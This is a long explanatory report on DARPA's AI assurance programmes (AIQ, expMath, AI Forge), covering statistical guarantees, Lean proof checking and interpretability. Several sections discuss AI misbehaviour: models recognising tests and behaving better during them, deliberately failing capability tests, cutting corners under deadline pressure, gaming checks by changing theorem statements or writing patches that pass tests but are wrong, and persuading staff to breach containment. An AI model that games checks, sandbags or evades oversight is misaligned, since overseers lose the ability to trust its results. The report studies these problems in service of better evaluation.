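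The engineers could also hold some data back from training and test on it. This will often work better for someone who only wants an estimate of the error. On a data set the size of BeaverTails, 18,445 held-out pairs would measure a judge's error to within one point and leave 94% of the data for training. Lamb and colleagues were more interested in small data sets, where every labeled example is valuable. Even on their smallest, Egida, which has 792 examples, the simple formulas give an allowance of 19 points for a ten-byte add-on trained on all the examples, and 6 points for one trained on half and tested on the other half.

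Unlike a plain test, PAC-Bayes offers a possible reason for good generalization, which matters for the "why" in DARPA's hypothesis. Lamb and colleagues reported that the length of an add-on's description predicted the tightness of its bound much better than the size of the judge did. This is largely because the formula for the bound contains the description length and not the judge's size. It would be more informative to know whether judges with shorter add-ons also lose less accuracy on new data. The higher test errors of LoRA-GT show that a short description alone doesn't make a judge good.

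Average error can also mislead when the outcome people worry about is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful. A judge that approves every output is wrong only 1% of the time, which satisfies a 17% bound, but it catches none of the harmful outputs. For safety, the engineers would need a separate bound on the share of harmful outputs that the judge misses, computed from harmful examples alone.

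The guarantee also covers only one model, with fixed weights, settings, system prompt and mix of user prompts. That mix can include attempts to trick the model, and Egida consists of such attempts. If the developer updates the model, someone has to label a new sample and compute the bound again. Lamb and colleagues list funders including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the British government's research agency, but not DARPA.

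*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds what a whole language model learns in its initial training. The bounds become tighter as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion, because larger models vary less in how well they predict each piece of text and are damaged less by rounding their parameters. This is encouraging, since it means the size of today's models doesn't make guarantees hopeless. However, the bounds concern how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and nobody has a reliable way to turn that into a guarantee about correct routes or sound advice. DARPA's solicitation lists linking prediction error to capabilities as one approach that teams could pursue.

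### What AIQ has produced so far

Kitware, the software company that also works on In the Moment and ASIMOV, leads AIQ's testing. Its contract is worth $3.7 million, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The main product of this work is an open-source toolkit, the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit. *MAGNET* (2025), a Kitware workshop paper, describes the toolkit as a prototype.

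MAGNET is for testing claims that theorists make about models, whereas most evaluation software measures how well a model performs. A researcher fills in an "evaluation card" with the claim, the assumptions it depends on, and the models and data to use. MAGNET then runs the experiment and reports whether the claim held. A claim might be that a model's accuracy on school math problems will change by no more than 5 points when someone rewords the questions. Because the card fixes the claim in advance, theorists can't adjust it after seeing the results, though they may still choose claims that are easy to meet.

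The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University that studies whether a language model gives consistent answers when the wording changes, how it performs on tasks it was not trained on, and how well it resists deliberate manipulation. The announcement doesn't name AIQ. But Soheil Feizi, one of the team's leaders, also co-wrote *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), which studies consistency and acknowledges an AIQ grant.

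Faghih and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks, two on facts and two on mathematics, and had a language model reword each one in several ways. They discarded rewordings that were too close to the original and used two automatic checks to discard those that changed the meaning. They then gave all the versions to 13 models, set to always give the same answer to the same text, so any difference in the answers had to come from the wording.

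Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but individual answers changed much more. When the researchers took GPT-3.5's most common result across all wordings of each question in one factual set, its accuracy rose by only half a point, yet that result differed from the one for the original wording on 16% of the questions. Accuracy can stay nearly the same when about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Across all the models and benchmarks, as many as 23% of questions changed in this way, and in up to 47% of cases different wordings of the same question led to conflicting results.

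The hypothetical MAGNET card would fail for most of these models. On the school math problems, 8 of the 13 models had an average accuracy across wordings more than 5 points below their accuracy on the originals. Faulty rewordings may explain part of that drop, because people who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in only 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. But Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks. The drop may also have occurred because the models saw the original questions, which are public, during training. In either case, a statistical guarantee based on the original wording would not have covered the reworded questions.

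Faghih and colleagues also counted how often a model got at least one version of a question right and how often it got every version right. The gap was large, which suggests that models often have knowledge they don't reliably use. Models recovered some of this knowledge when they reworded the question before answering. The newest of the 13 models dates from 2025, and later ones may answer more consistently. The paper confirms and measures the problem Shafto described in 2024, but it doesn't provide the guarantee he wanted.

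SRI International, which also works on ANSR, received an AIQ contract worth $1,768,725 on May 15, 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a record of federal contract notices. This contract, the Kitware contract and the Maryland award total about $7.3 million. The total for the whole program is probably higher, because Kitware describes AIQ as having many teams.

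The program has also helped to organize a research community. On July 10, 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul held a workshop on connecting theory with testing. Several of the workshop's organizers, including Kitware's Brian Hu, work on AIQ. ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026) describes the aim as guarantees, stated in advance, about what happens when a model grows, its inputs change, or a task combines several skills. The organizers promised a white paper, a checklist for designing benchmarks and a set of challenge problems. According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), the workshop was one of 44 that the conference chose from 247 proposals, and the workshop accepted more than 100 papers. Shafto's talk included recent work on using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a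 computer can check proofs. That could catch errors in a theorem about generalization, but it would not show whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real model, which MAGNET is meant to test.

SRI's contract dates from four months after the program's planned start. If the other teams began at about the same time, the first phase would have ended in mid-November 2026. Neither DARPA's program page, *AIQ*, nor Kitware's August account mentions a second phase or any evaluation results, so it is unclear whether the second phase has begun or any team has met the 5% target. The public record so far includes a testing tool, a careful measurement of inconsistency and a well-attended workshop, but no guarantee for a model in use.

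### What a model can do and what it will do

AIQ is about capabilities, meaning what a model can do under favorable conditions, rather than propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has several options. Capabilities are the right concern for many military uses, because a model that often misreads maps is dangerous even if its training was well-intentioned.

A model that can do a task correctly may still not do so, however. Suppose the routing model can tell legal routes from illegal ones 99% of the time. If its training rewarded punctual deliveries, it may still plan a route through the forbidden zone when a deadline is tight. It would score very well on a test of which routes are legal, but a correct theorem about that score would not cover what it does under time pressure. Much of alignment research is about such cases, in which a system can identify the right action but takes a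 different one.

A guarantee of inability would be more useful for alignment, because a model that can't write a working exploit won't write one, whatever its propensities. DARPA's solicitation mentions guarantees of "inability" as well as ability. But inability is much harder to establish by testing than ability, because a failed test shows only that the model failed under those conditions. Faghih and colleagues found many questions that a model got wrong in the original wording and right in another. A model might also fail a test on purpose, for instance if it had learned in training that showing a dangerous skill leads to restrictions. To turn failed tests into a guarantee, researchers would need a theory of what the best possible prompt or further training could bring out, and no published AIQ result provides one yet.

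Hoeffding's inequality applies to any outcome that an observer can mark yes or no, so it covers propensities as well as capabilities. Engineers could give the model 738 orders with tight deadlines, count how often it plans a route through the zone, and estimate its propensity to cut corners to within 5 percentage points. The estimate would still assume that test and use are alike, which is much harder to defend for propensities than for capabilities.

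### When a model can recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. The engineers could have prepared for the crisis that changed the mix of orders by adding more complicated orders to the test, but adding test cases doesn't help if the model recognizes the new ones too.

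Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes a share *q* of all tests. Out of *n* trials, only *n*(1 − *q*) then carry any information about how it behaves in service. After *n* trials without a failure, the engineers can rule out only failure rates above about:

3 / (*n*(1 − *q*))

If the model recognizes 99% of its tests, 3 million clean trials count as only 30,000, which rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. If it recognizes all of them, it could pass every test and still misbehave at every opportunity in deployment. The formula also assumes that the tests a model fails to recognize are typical, which is optimistic because the tests that matter most may be the easiest to recognize, such as a scenario where someone has left a password in an obvious place.

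PAC-Bayes bounds have the same weakness. A judge's guarantee covers only outputs like those in its labeled sample, so the bound won't apply if the model being judged behaves differently once deployed.

But statistical guarantees are still possible despite evaluation awareness. A model's behavior depends on its weights, its inputs and chance. If the test inputs were a random sample of the inputs it gets in service, the model would have no way to tell the two apart, and Hoeffding's inequality would hold even for a deceptive model. The practical question is therefore how to make tests that match real use.

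### What measuring propensities would require

The most direct method is to test on real inputs. The supply unit could feed the model live orders while human planners do the actual routing, then compare the two sets of routes. No drone would fly a route the model planned, and nothing in the orders would reveal the test to the model. This works well for single decisions. An agent that acts in many steps is harder to test this way because it sees the results of each step. The engineers would have to simulate those results, and a capable model might notice the simulation.

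Evaluators could instead let the model do the real work and check a random sample of its actions afterwards. Since the test is then real use, the model's awareness of testing can't distort the result, as long as it can't tell which actions they will check. But every failure in the sample has really happened, which is tolerable for badly written reports or slow routes but not for a failure that kills people. The rarer and worse the failure, the more real trials the guarantee needs.

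Checking millions of actions also requires an automatic judge, whose errors weaken the guarantee. If the judge misses 20% of violations, the number of trials needed rises from 3 million to 3.75 million. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, people have to review 30,000 of them. Guarantees for judges would be valuable, but current ones are far too weak to support detection of one-in-a-million events without human review.

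The sampling theorems cover only situations that had some chance of being in the sample, and a sample of past inputs can't include situations that have never occurred. For example, a model might behave well until a war starts, or until it first gets the chance to copy itself to another computer. Engineers can invent such situations, but a model might recognize them as tests, and nobody knows how often they will arise in reality.

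DARPA has shown some interest in measuring propensities. According to Granted AI (2026), a vendor's blog about grants, a DARPA call to small businesses from September 2026 offers $1.8 million for a simulated market in which researchers give AI systems incentives and watch what they do. Researchers wouldn't need to list every kind of harm in advance, and the simulation could reveal behavior, such as collusion, that a test would miss. But the market is artificial, so its results would be reliable only for models that don't recognize it as a simulation or that behave the same way when they do.

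AIQ aims to assess models without looking inside them, which is a disadvantage here. Two models can have identical test records, one because it is dependable and the other because it recognizes tests, and no theorem that uses only those records can tell them apart. Evidence from a model's internal workings might distinguish them, for instance if researchers could find what changes inside the network when it identifies a test and then suppress that signal. They would still have to show that the model otherwise behaves as it does in deployment. AI Forge, which DARPA launched while AIQ was still running, combines research on models' internals with a challenge on predictive evaluation.

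## 2025 to 2026: AI for pure mathematics (expMath)

AIQ tries to predict how well a model will do on work that nobody has checked. Mathematicians often don't need such a prediction, because a computer can check each finished proof. At the end of April 2025, DARPA called for proposals for Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), a program to build an AI "co-author" for research mathematicians. Shafto manages both programs. DARPA assumed that AI was still far from research-level mathematics, but that was no longer true within months of the teams starting work. The program is also concerned with how people can rely on mathematics they did not write, a problem that has become more pressing.

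### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) gives two reasons why mathematics is slow. Mathematicians have to break problems by hand into lemmas, smaller statements that together prove the theorem. They then have to prove each lemma, and a proof can have gaps. Andrew Wiles needed more than a year to correct the gap in his original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DARPA thought AI was little help because developers were aiming at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. It hypothesized that automating the search for good, reusable lemmas would speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude.

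One technical area builds the AI and the other evaluates it, and as in AIQ, no one may work in both. DARPA suggested that evaluators take a research paper and remove a lemma. The AI then has to supply that lemma or an equivalent one, translate it into a formal language, prove it, and explain the proof in ordinary language. By the end of the 36-month program, the AI should succeed on 90% of test problems and take a hundredth of the time a graduate student needs to reproduce the solution by hand. Evaluations take place every six months and should cover partial differential equations, number theory and computational complexity.

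Removing a lemma from a paper tests whether an AI can follow an existing line of thought. Success is weaker evidence that the AI can find a new one, because the rest of the paper shows what the missing lemma is for.

DARPA chose 13 teams in March 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). UCLA's team, which includes the Fields medalist Terence Tao, is automating the process from finding lemmas to proving them. Its contract runs to March 2029, and DARPA received 43 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026). Maryland and MIT have $2.6 million to record how experts break problems down, including their failed attempts, and to train AI on those records (University of Maryland's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*). New York University (NYU) is building a translator between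 LaTeX, the system mathematicians use to typeset papers, and the proof language Lean. Translating one page takes an expert anywhere from a day to several weeks, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*.

### How a small program checks an untrusted one

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. With AI, the work goes roughly like this:

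1. A mathematician states a theorem in ordinary language.
2. The AI proposes lemmas that would prove it.
3. The AI translates the theorem and the lemmas into Lean.
4. The AI looks for a proof of each lemma, often running Lean many times and correcting its errors.
5. Lean expands the finished proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

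For example, the AI might be asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself. So if *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, the proof must include a number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. The AI offers *r* + *s*, and the kernel confirms that (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*) equals *a* + *b*. If the AI had offered *r* × *s*, the equation would not follow from the rules and the kernel would reject the proof.

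The kernel checks a proof the same way whatever its source. If a stranger claims that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, even if the stranger is a habitual liar. Similarly, people can accept a proof from an AI whose workings they don't understand and whose aims they doubt. Evaluation awareness doesn't matter either, because the kernel checks the proof, not the model's behavior. An AI that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is still useful, since the kernel rejects the other 999.

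People do have to trust the kernel, the axioms, and the software around them. Lean allows users to add axioms, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. A model can also redefine notation so that a statement looks the same but means something else. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors, therefore allows only three standard axioms. Its maintainers also use separate tools to guard against such tampering (*Formal Conjectures*, 2026). These loopholes become more dangerous as models get better at finding them, but engineers can close each one in code once they know about it.

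### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that this statement is what the mathematician meant. One error that contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had to fix shows how a formal statement can differ from the intended one.

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that a quadratic whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 1, never has a root that is a whole number or a fraction. The collection once defined "all coefficients are odd" like this:

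`∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`

In words, for every natural number *i*, the coefficient of *xⁱ* in the polynomial *f* is odd. That looks right, but Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of *x*. For *x*² + 3*x* + 1, starting from the constant term, they are 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on forever. Zero is even, so this polynomial does not meet the definition, and neither does any other. The theorem now has a very short proof:

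1. Let *f* be a quadratic that meets the definition.
2. Then its coefficient of *x*³ is odd.
3. But *f* is a quadratic, so that coefficient is 0, which is even.
4. This is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that *f* has no such root.

Every step is valid and the kernel would accept the proof, but the mathematician learns nothing from it about *x*² + 3*x* + 1. The same steps would also prove that every such quadratic does have a fraction as a root.

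The contributors corrected the definition to look only at coefficients up to the polynomial's degree:

`∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)`

Now the proof takes some thought. If *p*/*q* is a root of *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, in lowest terms, then *ap*² + *bpq* + *cq*² = 0. Since *p* and *q* can't both be even, there are three cases, and in each the left side is odd, so it can't be zero.

An AI that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something will easily find the short proof, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone, much as AI repair agents found patches that passed every test but were wrong. A simple defense is to test the definition by trying to prove in Lean that *x*² + 3*x* + 1 has odd coefficients, which is impossible under the faulty version. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 small test statements for this kind of check.

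Its maintainers also have AI systems try to prove and disprove the open problems, and most of the results expose bad translations. But the faulty theorem about quadratics is true as written, so nobody could disprove it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that a search for false statements can't find a true statement that differs from the intended one.

### How well AI translates mathematics

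A translation is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original. In *Formal Conjectures*, contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements, and about 87% of the errors arose in translation. The rest came from conventions the source left unstated or from mistakes in the source. Human experts review every contribution, yet an audit of 100 statements found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly from the original but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Weaker statements are the most dangerous because someone could prove one and claim to have proved the original.

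*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often AI makes such errors on 227 statements from university textbooks. It counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well-formed code and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. The paper's own agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced well-formed code for 87.2% of the statements but passed the full test on only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between those figures were real errors. Access to Lean's error messages did most to help the agent write well-formed code, but almost half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of meaning. The agent had sometimes repaired the code by changing the theorem.

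Newer models do far better. When GPT-5.2 graded single attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% from each, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did this review, so it was partly judging its own work. The researchers had checked the review method against human judgments only on other systems' translations. In one audit, pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other on only 76 to 91% of cases.

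Textbook statements are also easier to translate than research, where the meaning of a sentence can depend on material many pages away. If a book states in its first chapter that all rings are commutative, a later theorem about "a ring" is about commutative rings, and a translator who sees only that theorem will get it wrong. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, built a test for this problem that pairs each phrase with its formal counterpart and spells out the assumptions behind the match. They found such matches difficult to recover. *MathAtlas* (2026) extends testing to graduate-level mathematics and to definitions, which earlier tests of faithfulness had left out. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) collects 197 cases from 18 real Lean projects to test whether a reviewer can spot a change of meaning. Until models have been evaluated on harder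 tests like these, their good scores on textbooks are limited evidence of how well they would handle research.

*FaithformBench* (2026) describes another error, specific to checking other people's work, called silent correction, in which the original claim is false but the translation is true. Suppose a paper claims that a result holds for all numbers when it holds only for positive ones. A helpful AI might add the missing condition, prove the corrected version, and leave everyone believing that Lean had confirmed the paper. Shafto hopes, among other things, to use automatic translation to check papers for correctness, and a translator that silently corrects mistakes would defeat this purpose.

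The NYU team leaves the final judgment to a person. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built with expMath money that gives each theorem one of several labels. "Formalized" means that Lean accepts the proof with no missing parts, and "verified" means that the proof has also passed checks for hidden axioms and altered statements. Only the mathematician can label a theorem "audited", after reading the formal statement, and the tool removes that label if anything the theorem depends on changes.

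In the team's one case study, a mathematician outlined the proof of a formula that counts the ways to write a number as a sum. Lea, running on GPT-5.5, turned the outline into a complete Lean proof. The mathematician sent 28 messages, most of them approving a definition or an approach. Only one step needed serious correction, because part of the system had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target. This supports the case for human review, though a single example doesn't show how often reviewers would catch such a substitution.

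### How events overtook the premise

*When you do the math, humans still rule* (Harvard Gazette, February 2026) reported that AI still largely couldn't match top experts in research mathematics. That month, in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto (2026) guessed that in 2027 or 2028 AI would reach the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each.

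In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with Lean checking the proofs, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*. By July, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when polynomial equations can be reversed. In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, by proving that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 problems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers said that within the year AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral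 student to that of a top researcher.

Companies have also begun to translate mathematics on a large scale. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the startup Axiom describes turning the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. At NYU's fastest rate of a page a day, one expert would need about 30 working years to translate it. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) notes that on September 4 Anthropic published an account of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, the subject of DARPA's example.

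### What a public program still adds

DARPA's program page, *expMath*, still describes a wide gap between the best AI and research in pure mathematics. Shafto gave a better reason for the program in Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language*, calling trust the "core bottleneck in mathematics". Shafto wants to turn what is now "a hot mess of papers, text books and human heads" into one body of work that younger mathematicians can navigate. Shafto added that users still need expertise because somebody has to find the AI's mistakes.

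This reason has become stronger as companies produce more mathematics than people can read. A company that proves a famous theorem benefits from a generous reading of the problem, so it helps if somebody else has already written down what counts as a solution. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used the statement in *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so OpenAI did not choose what it had to prove. Google, OpenAI's competitor, maintains that collection, so public money isn't strictly necessary for this. But companies have less reason to pay for careful statements of less famous problems, which make up most of mathematics.

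Public funding can also pay for independent measurement and shared tools. UC Irvine's *DARPA grant for AI to drive math breakthroughs* (2026) describes a $2.6 million project to measure whether AI helps mathematicians make progress on unsolved problems. Jesse Wolfson, a mathematician there, thinks problems with known answers are the wrong test. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which all six UCLA investigators contributed, sets out what evidence different claims need. For instance, someone who announces a solution to an open problem should show that the proof is valid, the formal statement is faithful to the problem, and the result is new. DARPA strongly encourages open-source software, and NYU has released Lea for anyone to use.

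The program would find it hard to compete with companies at solving problems. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, the same month DARPA awarded UCLA $5 million for three years. Lea's case study ran on an OpenAI model. For *Hardy--Littlewood Constants Beyond Polarization* (2026), a paper partly from the same NYU project, mathematicians used ChatGPT to test their ideas. For another, *Symmetric Kahane--Salem--Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), they used Lea to check several proofs, then verified its output themselves.

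DARPA's targets don't reward the work that now looks most valuable. *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told applicants that evaluations would focus on fully automated systems and that the program was not studying how mathematicians and AI work together. Teams therefore have to show speed on a task that companies are already good at. A target for how often a mathematician using the tool notices a wrong statement would fit the current problem better.

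The program may also make AI more powerful in general. In The Telegraph India's *Professor Calculus*, Shafto called mathematics a "great test bed" for AI's main weakness and said that overcoming it could "unleash much more powerful AI". Anyone who worries about AI advancing faster than its safeguards could count that against expMath. The objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because companies have since made most of this progress without DARPA.

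### From theorems to software and AI safety

The same method could apply to software. Ashvin Swaminathan, who works at Axiom, calls formalization "a transferable skill". People would state formally what a program must do, an AI would write the program and a proof that it does so, and the kernel would check the proof. Engineers already verify chip designs this way. For most software, the proofs have required too much human labor, but AI is removing that obstacle.

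DARPA used a version of this argument to justify expMath. In the solicitation, it listed "faster, safer, and more effective AI algorithms" among the problems that depend on mathematics, and said that meeting legal, ethical and software requirements would take AI models that can provably stay consistent with natural-language documents. But when an applicant asked whether software verification would count in evaluating proposals or techniques, DARPA said no, so nobody in the program has to show that its methods work outside mathematics.

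Software needs a faithful specification just as a theorem does. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, and people agree on both.

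A more ambitious hope is to prove that an AI system itself is safe. A neural network is a precise mathematical object, so researchers can state and sometimes prove facts about it, such as that small changes to an image will not change its label. But few of the properties people care about can be stated this exactly. A formal rule against explaining how to make a poison, for instance, would have to refer to a reader's knowledge and intentions, and no theory of human behavior is exact enough for that. In the February 2026 talk, Shafto suggested formalizing fields such as programming and quantum computing, but considered behavioral science not yet ready because its theories are too limited to show what to write down. AI Forge's challenge on checking AI science will face the same difficulty wherever a claim has no formal statement.

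Supporters of formal methods can reply that proofs are useful even without a definition of harm. People can prove properties of the software that confines an AI, for instance that no one can copy a model's weights without two people's approval. Like ANSR's shields, this software works regardless of what the model has learned. An AI could even write it, provided that people wrote or audited the specification.

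This is a good reply for containment and for AI-written code, but a proof about a barrier doesn't cover an agent that persuades an employee to open it. Errors in a safety specification are also harder to notice than errors in mathematics. Mathematicians suspect the definition when a problem that has been open for fifty years turns out to have a four-line proof. But when a safety rule is easy to prove because it omits something important, people take the proof as good news and don't notice the omission until the system fails.

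Proving things about AI systems also requires mathematics that describes how they behave, and another DARPA program aims to develop some of it. On April 7, 2026, the agency's Defense Sciences Office published *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), a call for work on the mathematics of communication between AI agents. In its answers to applicants, DARPA (2026) required a theory of why an approach works and ruled out proposals that only improve performance. Teams will test their theories on scientific discovery. Their agents must first rediscover a known law after training only on literature that predates its discovery, and later find a new one. Such a theory might eventually help people oversee groups of agents, although the tests measure discovery rather than oversight.

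## 2025 to 2026: interpretability and control become a program of their own (AI Forge)

AI Forge, DARPA's joint program with the National Science Foundation (NSF), addresses how a large neural network reaches its answers and which goals it has learned. Neither AI Quantified nor expMath addresses these questions. AI Forge's first report lists misaligned goals among the causes of AI failures, and much of its vocabulary comes from alignment research.

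### From a White House instruction to a call for research

In July 2025 the White House published a national strategy, America's AI Action Plan. One sentence in it calls for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack. DARPA was to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's first report on research challenges, includes the sentence in a footnote.

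AI Forge began with three fields chosen by the White House, whereas AI Quantified had begun with a hypothesis about mathematics. DARPA then had to find problems in those fields. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models), chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to DARPA's report, which does not name the companies, the participants reached a consensus on the challenges.

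DARPA published the report, with 15 challenges, on June 1, 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), released the same day, asked universities to describe what they could contribute. Each university had three weeks to send a single reply, authorized by a senior administrator. Nearly 130 replied. DARPA took this as proof of an urgent national demand for the program, but it is better evidence that universities want research money, since a reply took at most eight pages and put the university on a list of possible partners.

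DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), gives the program's hypothesis that "pre-competitive" research, which companies can share before they compete over products, can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Counting deployments would not show whether AI had become more dependable, because deployments could also rise if fluent explanations made officials less careful. The report sets a better goal, that officials should deploy AI with "justified confidence, backed by evidence", which is almost exactly what assurance means. Although NSF is a civilian agency, it describes the program in the same national-security terms.

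Alignment researchers heard about the program partly through LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss their work. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post there, reprinted a letter from the program manager, Matthew Marge, and called the program "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military use. DARPA hopes the research will make advanced AI fit for military use.

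### How the forum works

AI Forge runs through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. Riverside Research, which describes itself as a national security nonprofit (Riverside Research, 2026), handles the calls and contracts. GovSignals, a software company, runs the website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the selection process. Riverside Research posts a call to the forum's members, and universities answer with abstracts of up to five pages. A governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-lead, invites some teams to a Pitch Day and picks the winners. Each winning team then has 12 months for its project, which DARPA calls a Project Venture, and demonstrates the results to the council at the end.

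The council has a lot of discretion in judging those demonstrations. AI Quantified and expMath have numeric targets, but the AI Forge report sets none.

In June, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, from $750,000 to $3 million or more each. According to GovSignals, the limit for each first-cycle award was $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead, with cloud computing budgeted separately. Five projects at that limit would cost $7.5 million, one and a half times what UCLA alone received from expMath.

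Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. The forum has 129 universities, so the 15 challenges will receive fewer than nine abstracts each on average. If the council funds five projects, at least ten challenges will have no funded project. A university with several strong alignment groups has to choose between them, though its researchers may join teams led from elsewhere. Independent research nonprofits, which do a good deal of alignment work, can't lead a project and can join one only if Riverside Research approves. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents.

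In return, DARPA wants teams to release their work under a permissive license, so alignment researchers outside the program could use it.

According to Marge (2026), in the August talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, the companies have a seat on a scientific advisory board. The university teams get computing power, realistic data and credits for using the companies' models. Marge's list of benefits also includes shared intellectual property, early software releases, a pool of talent and facility security clearances, most of which would interest companies more than universities.

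The credits may not be enough for the research DARPA wants most. Ordinary credits let researchers query a model but not inspect its weights or internal signals, and research on internal causes requires access to both. Unless a company grants deeper access, teams will have to study open-weight models and hope the findings carry over to stronger ones. AI Quantified has the same problem, but it matters more in AI Forge because DARPA promised access to frontier models as a main benefit of joining.

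### Interpretability: from what mattered to what caused it

AI Forge's interpretability challenges cover a model's internal workings and its observed behavior. DARPA wants "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that help a particular person do a particular job, with benchmarks to show that they do. This is a sensible response to the mixed results of the earlier Explainable AI program.

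**Causal interpretability.** DARPA criticizes many current methods for showing only that some feature mattered to a decision. The first challenge is to make testable causal claims about which internal mechanism produces a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress.

The invented supply drone shows the difference. On every map it trained on, the forbidden zone happened to cover houses. Suppose researchers find a signal in its network that is high on 95% of the occasions when the drone turns away. The signal might stand for zones or for houses, or it might accompany the turn without causing it. More flights over the same maps can't settle the matter, because zones and houses always occur together there. The researchers have to intervene. They fly the drone in simulation over open farmland, hold the signal high on half of the flights and low on the other half, and compare:

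effect = *P*(turn away | *do*(signal high)) − *P*(turn away | *do*(signal low))

The *do* notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the researchers set the signal to that value rather than just observing it. If the drone turns away on 88 of 100 flights with the signal held high and on 6 of 100 with it held low, the effect is 82 percentage points, and the signal drives the turn. To find out what the signal represents, the researchers then stop setting it and vary the map, showing the drone houses without a zone and a zone without houses. If the signal rises only for houses, they have found goal misgeneralization before the drone has flown into a zone over farmland.

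A large language model is much harder to study this way. It has millions of candidate signals, and many decisions depend on several at once. Holding a signal at an artificial value can put the network into a state it would never reach in normal use. Suppressing a signal can also have no visible effect because another part of the network takes over, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the signal didn't matter. DARPA also asks how a model's logic shifts while it operates, which makes the task harder still.

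The fairest test of a causal account is whether it improves predictions. Researchers could use the mechanism alone to predict what the drone will do on unfamiliar maps, then fly it there. Their predictions should be more accurate than those based only on the drone's past behavior. AI Quantified's methods, which use only test results, would provide a good baseline. If both sets of predictions were equally accurate, the causal account might still be true, but it would add little to an assurance case.

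**Long-horizon failures.** The second challenge concerns an AI system that fails only after a long series of interactions and whose internals the investigators can't see. DARPA wants them to find the root cause and support the finding with evidence that others can test.

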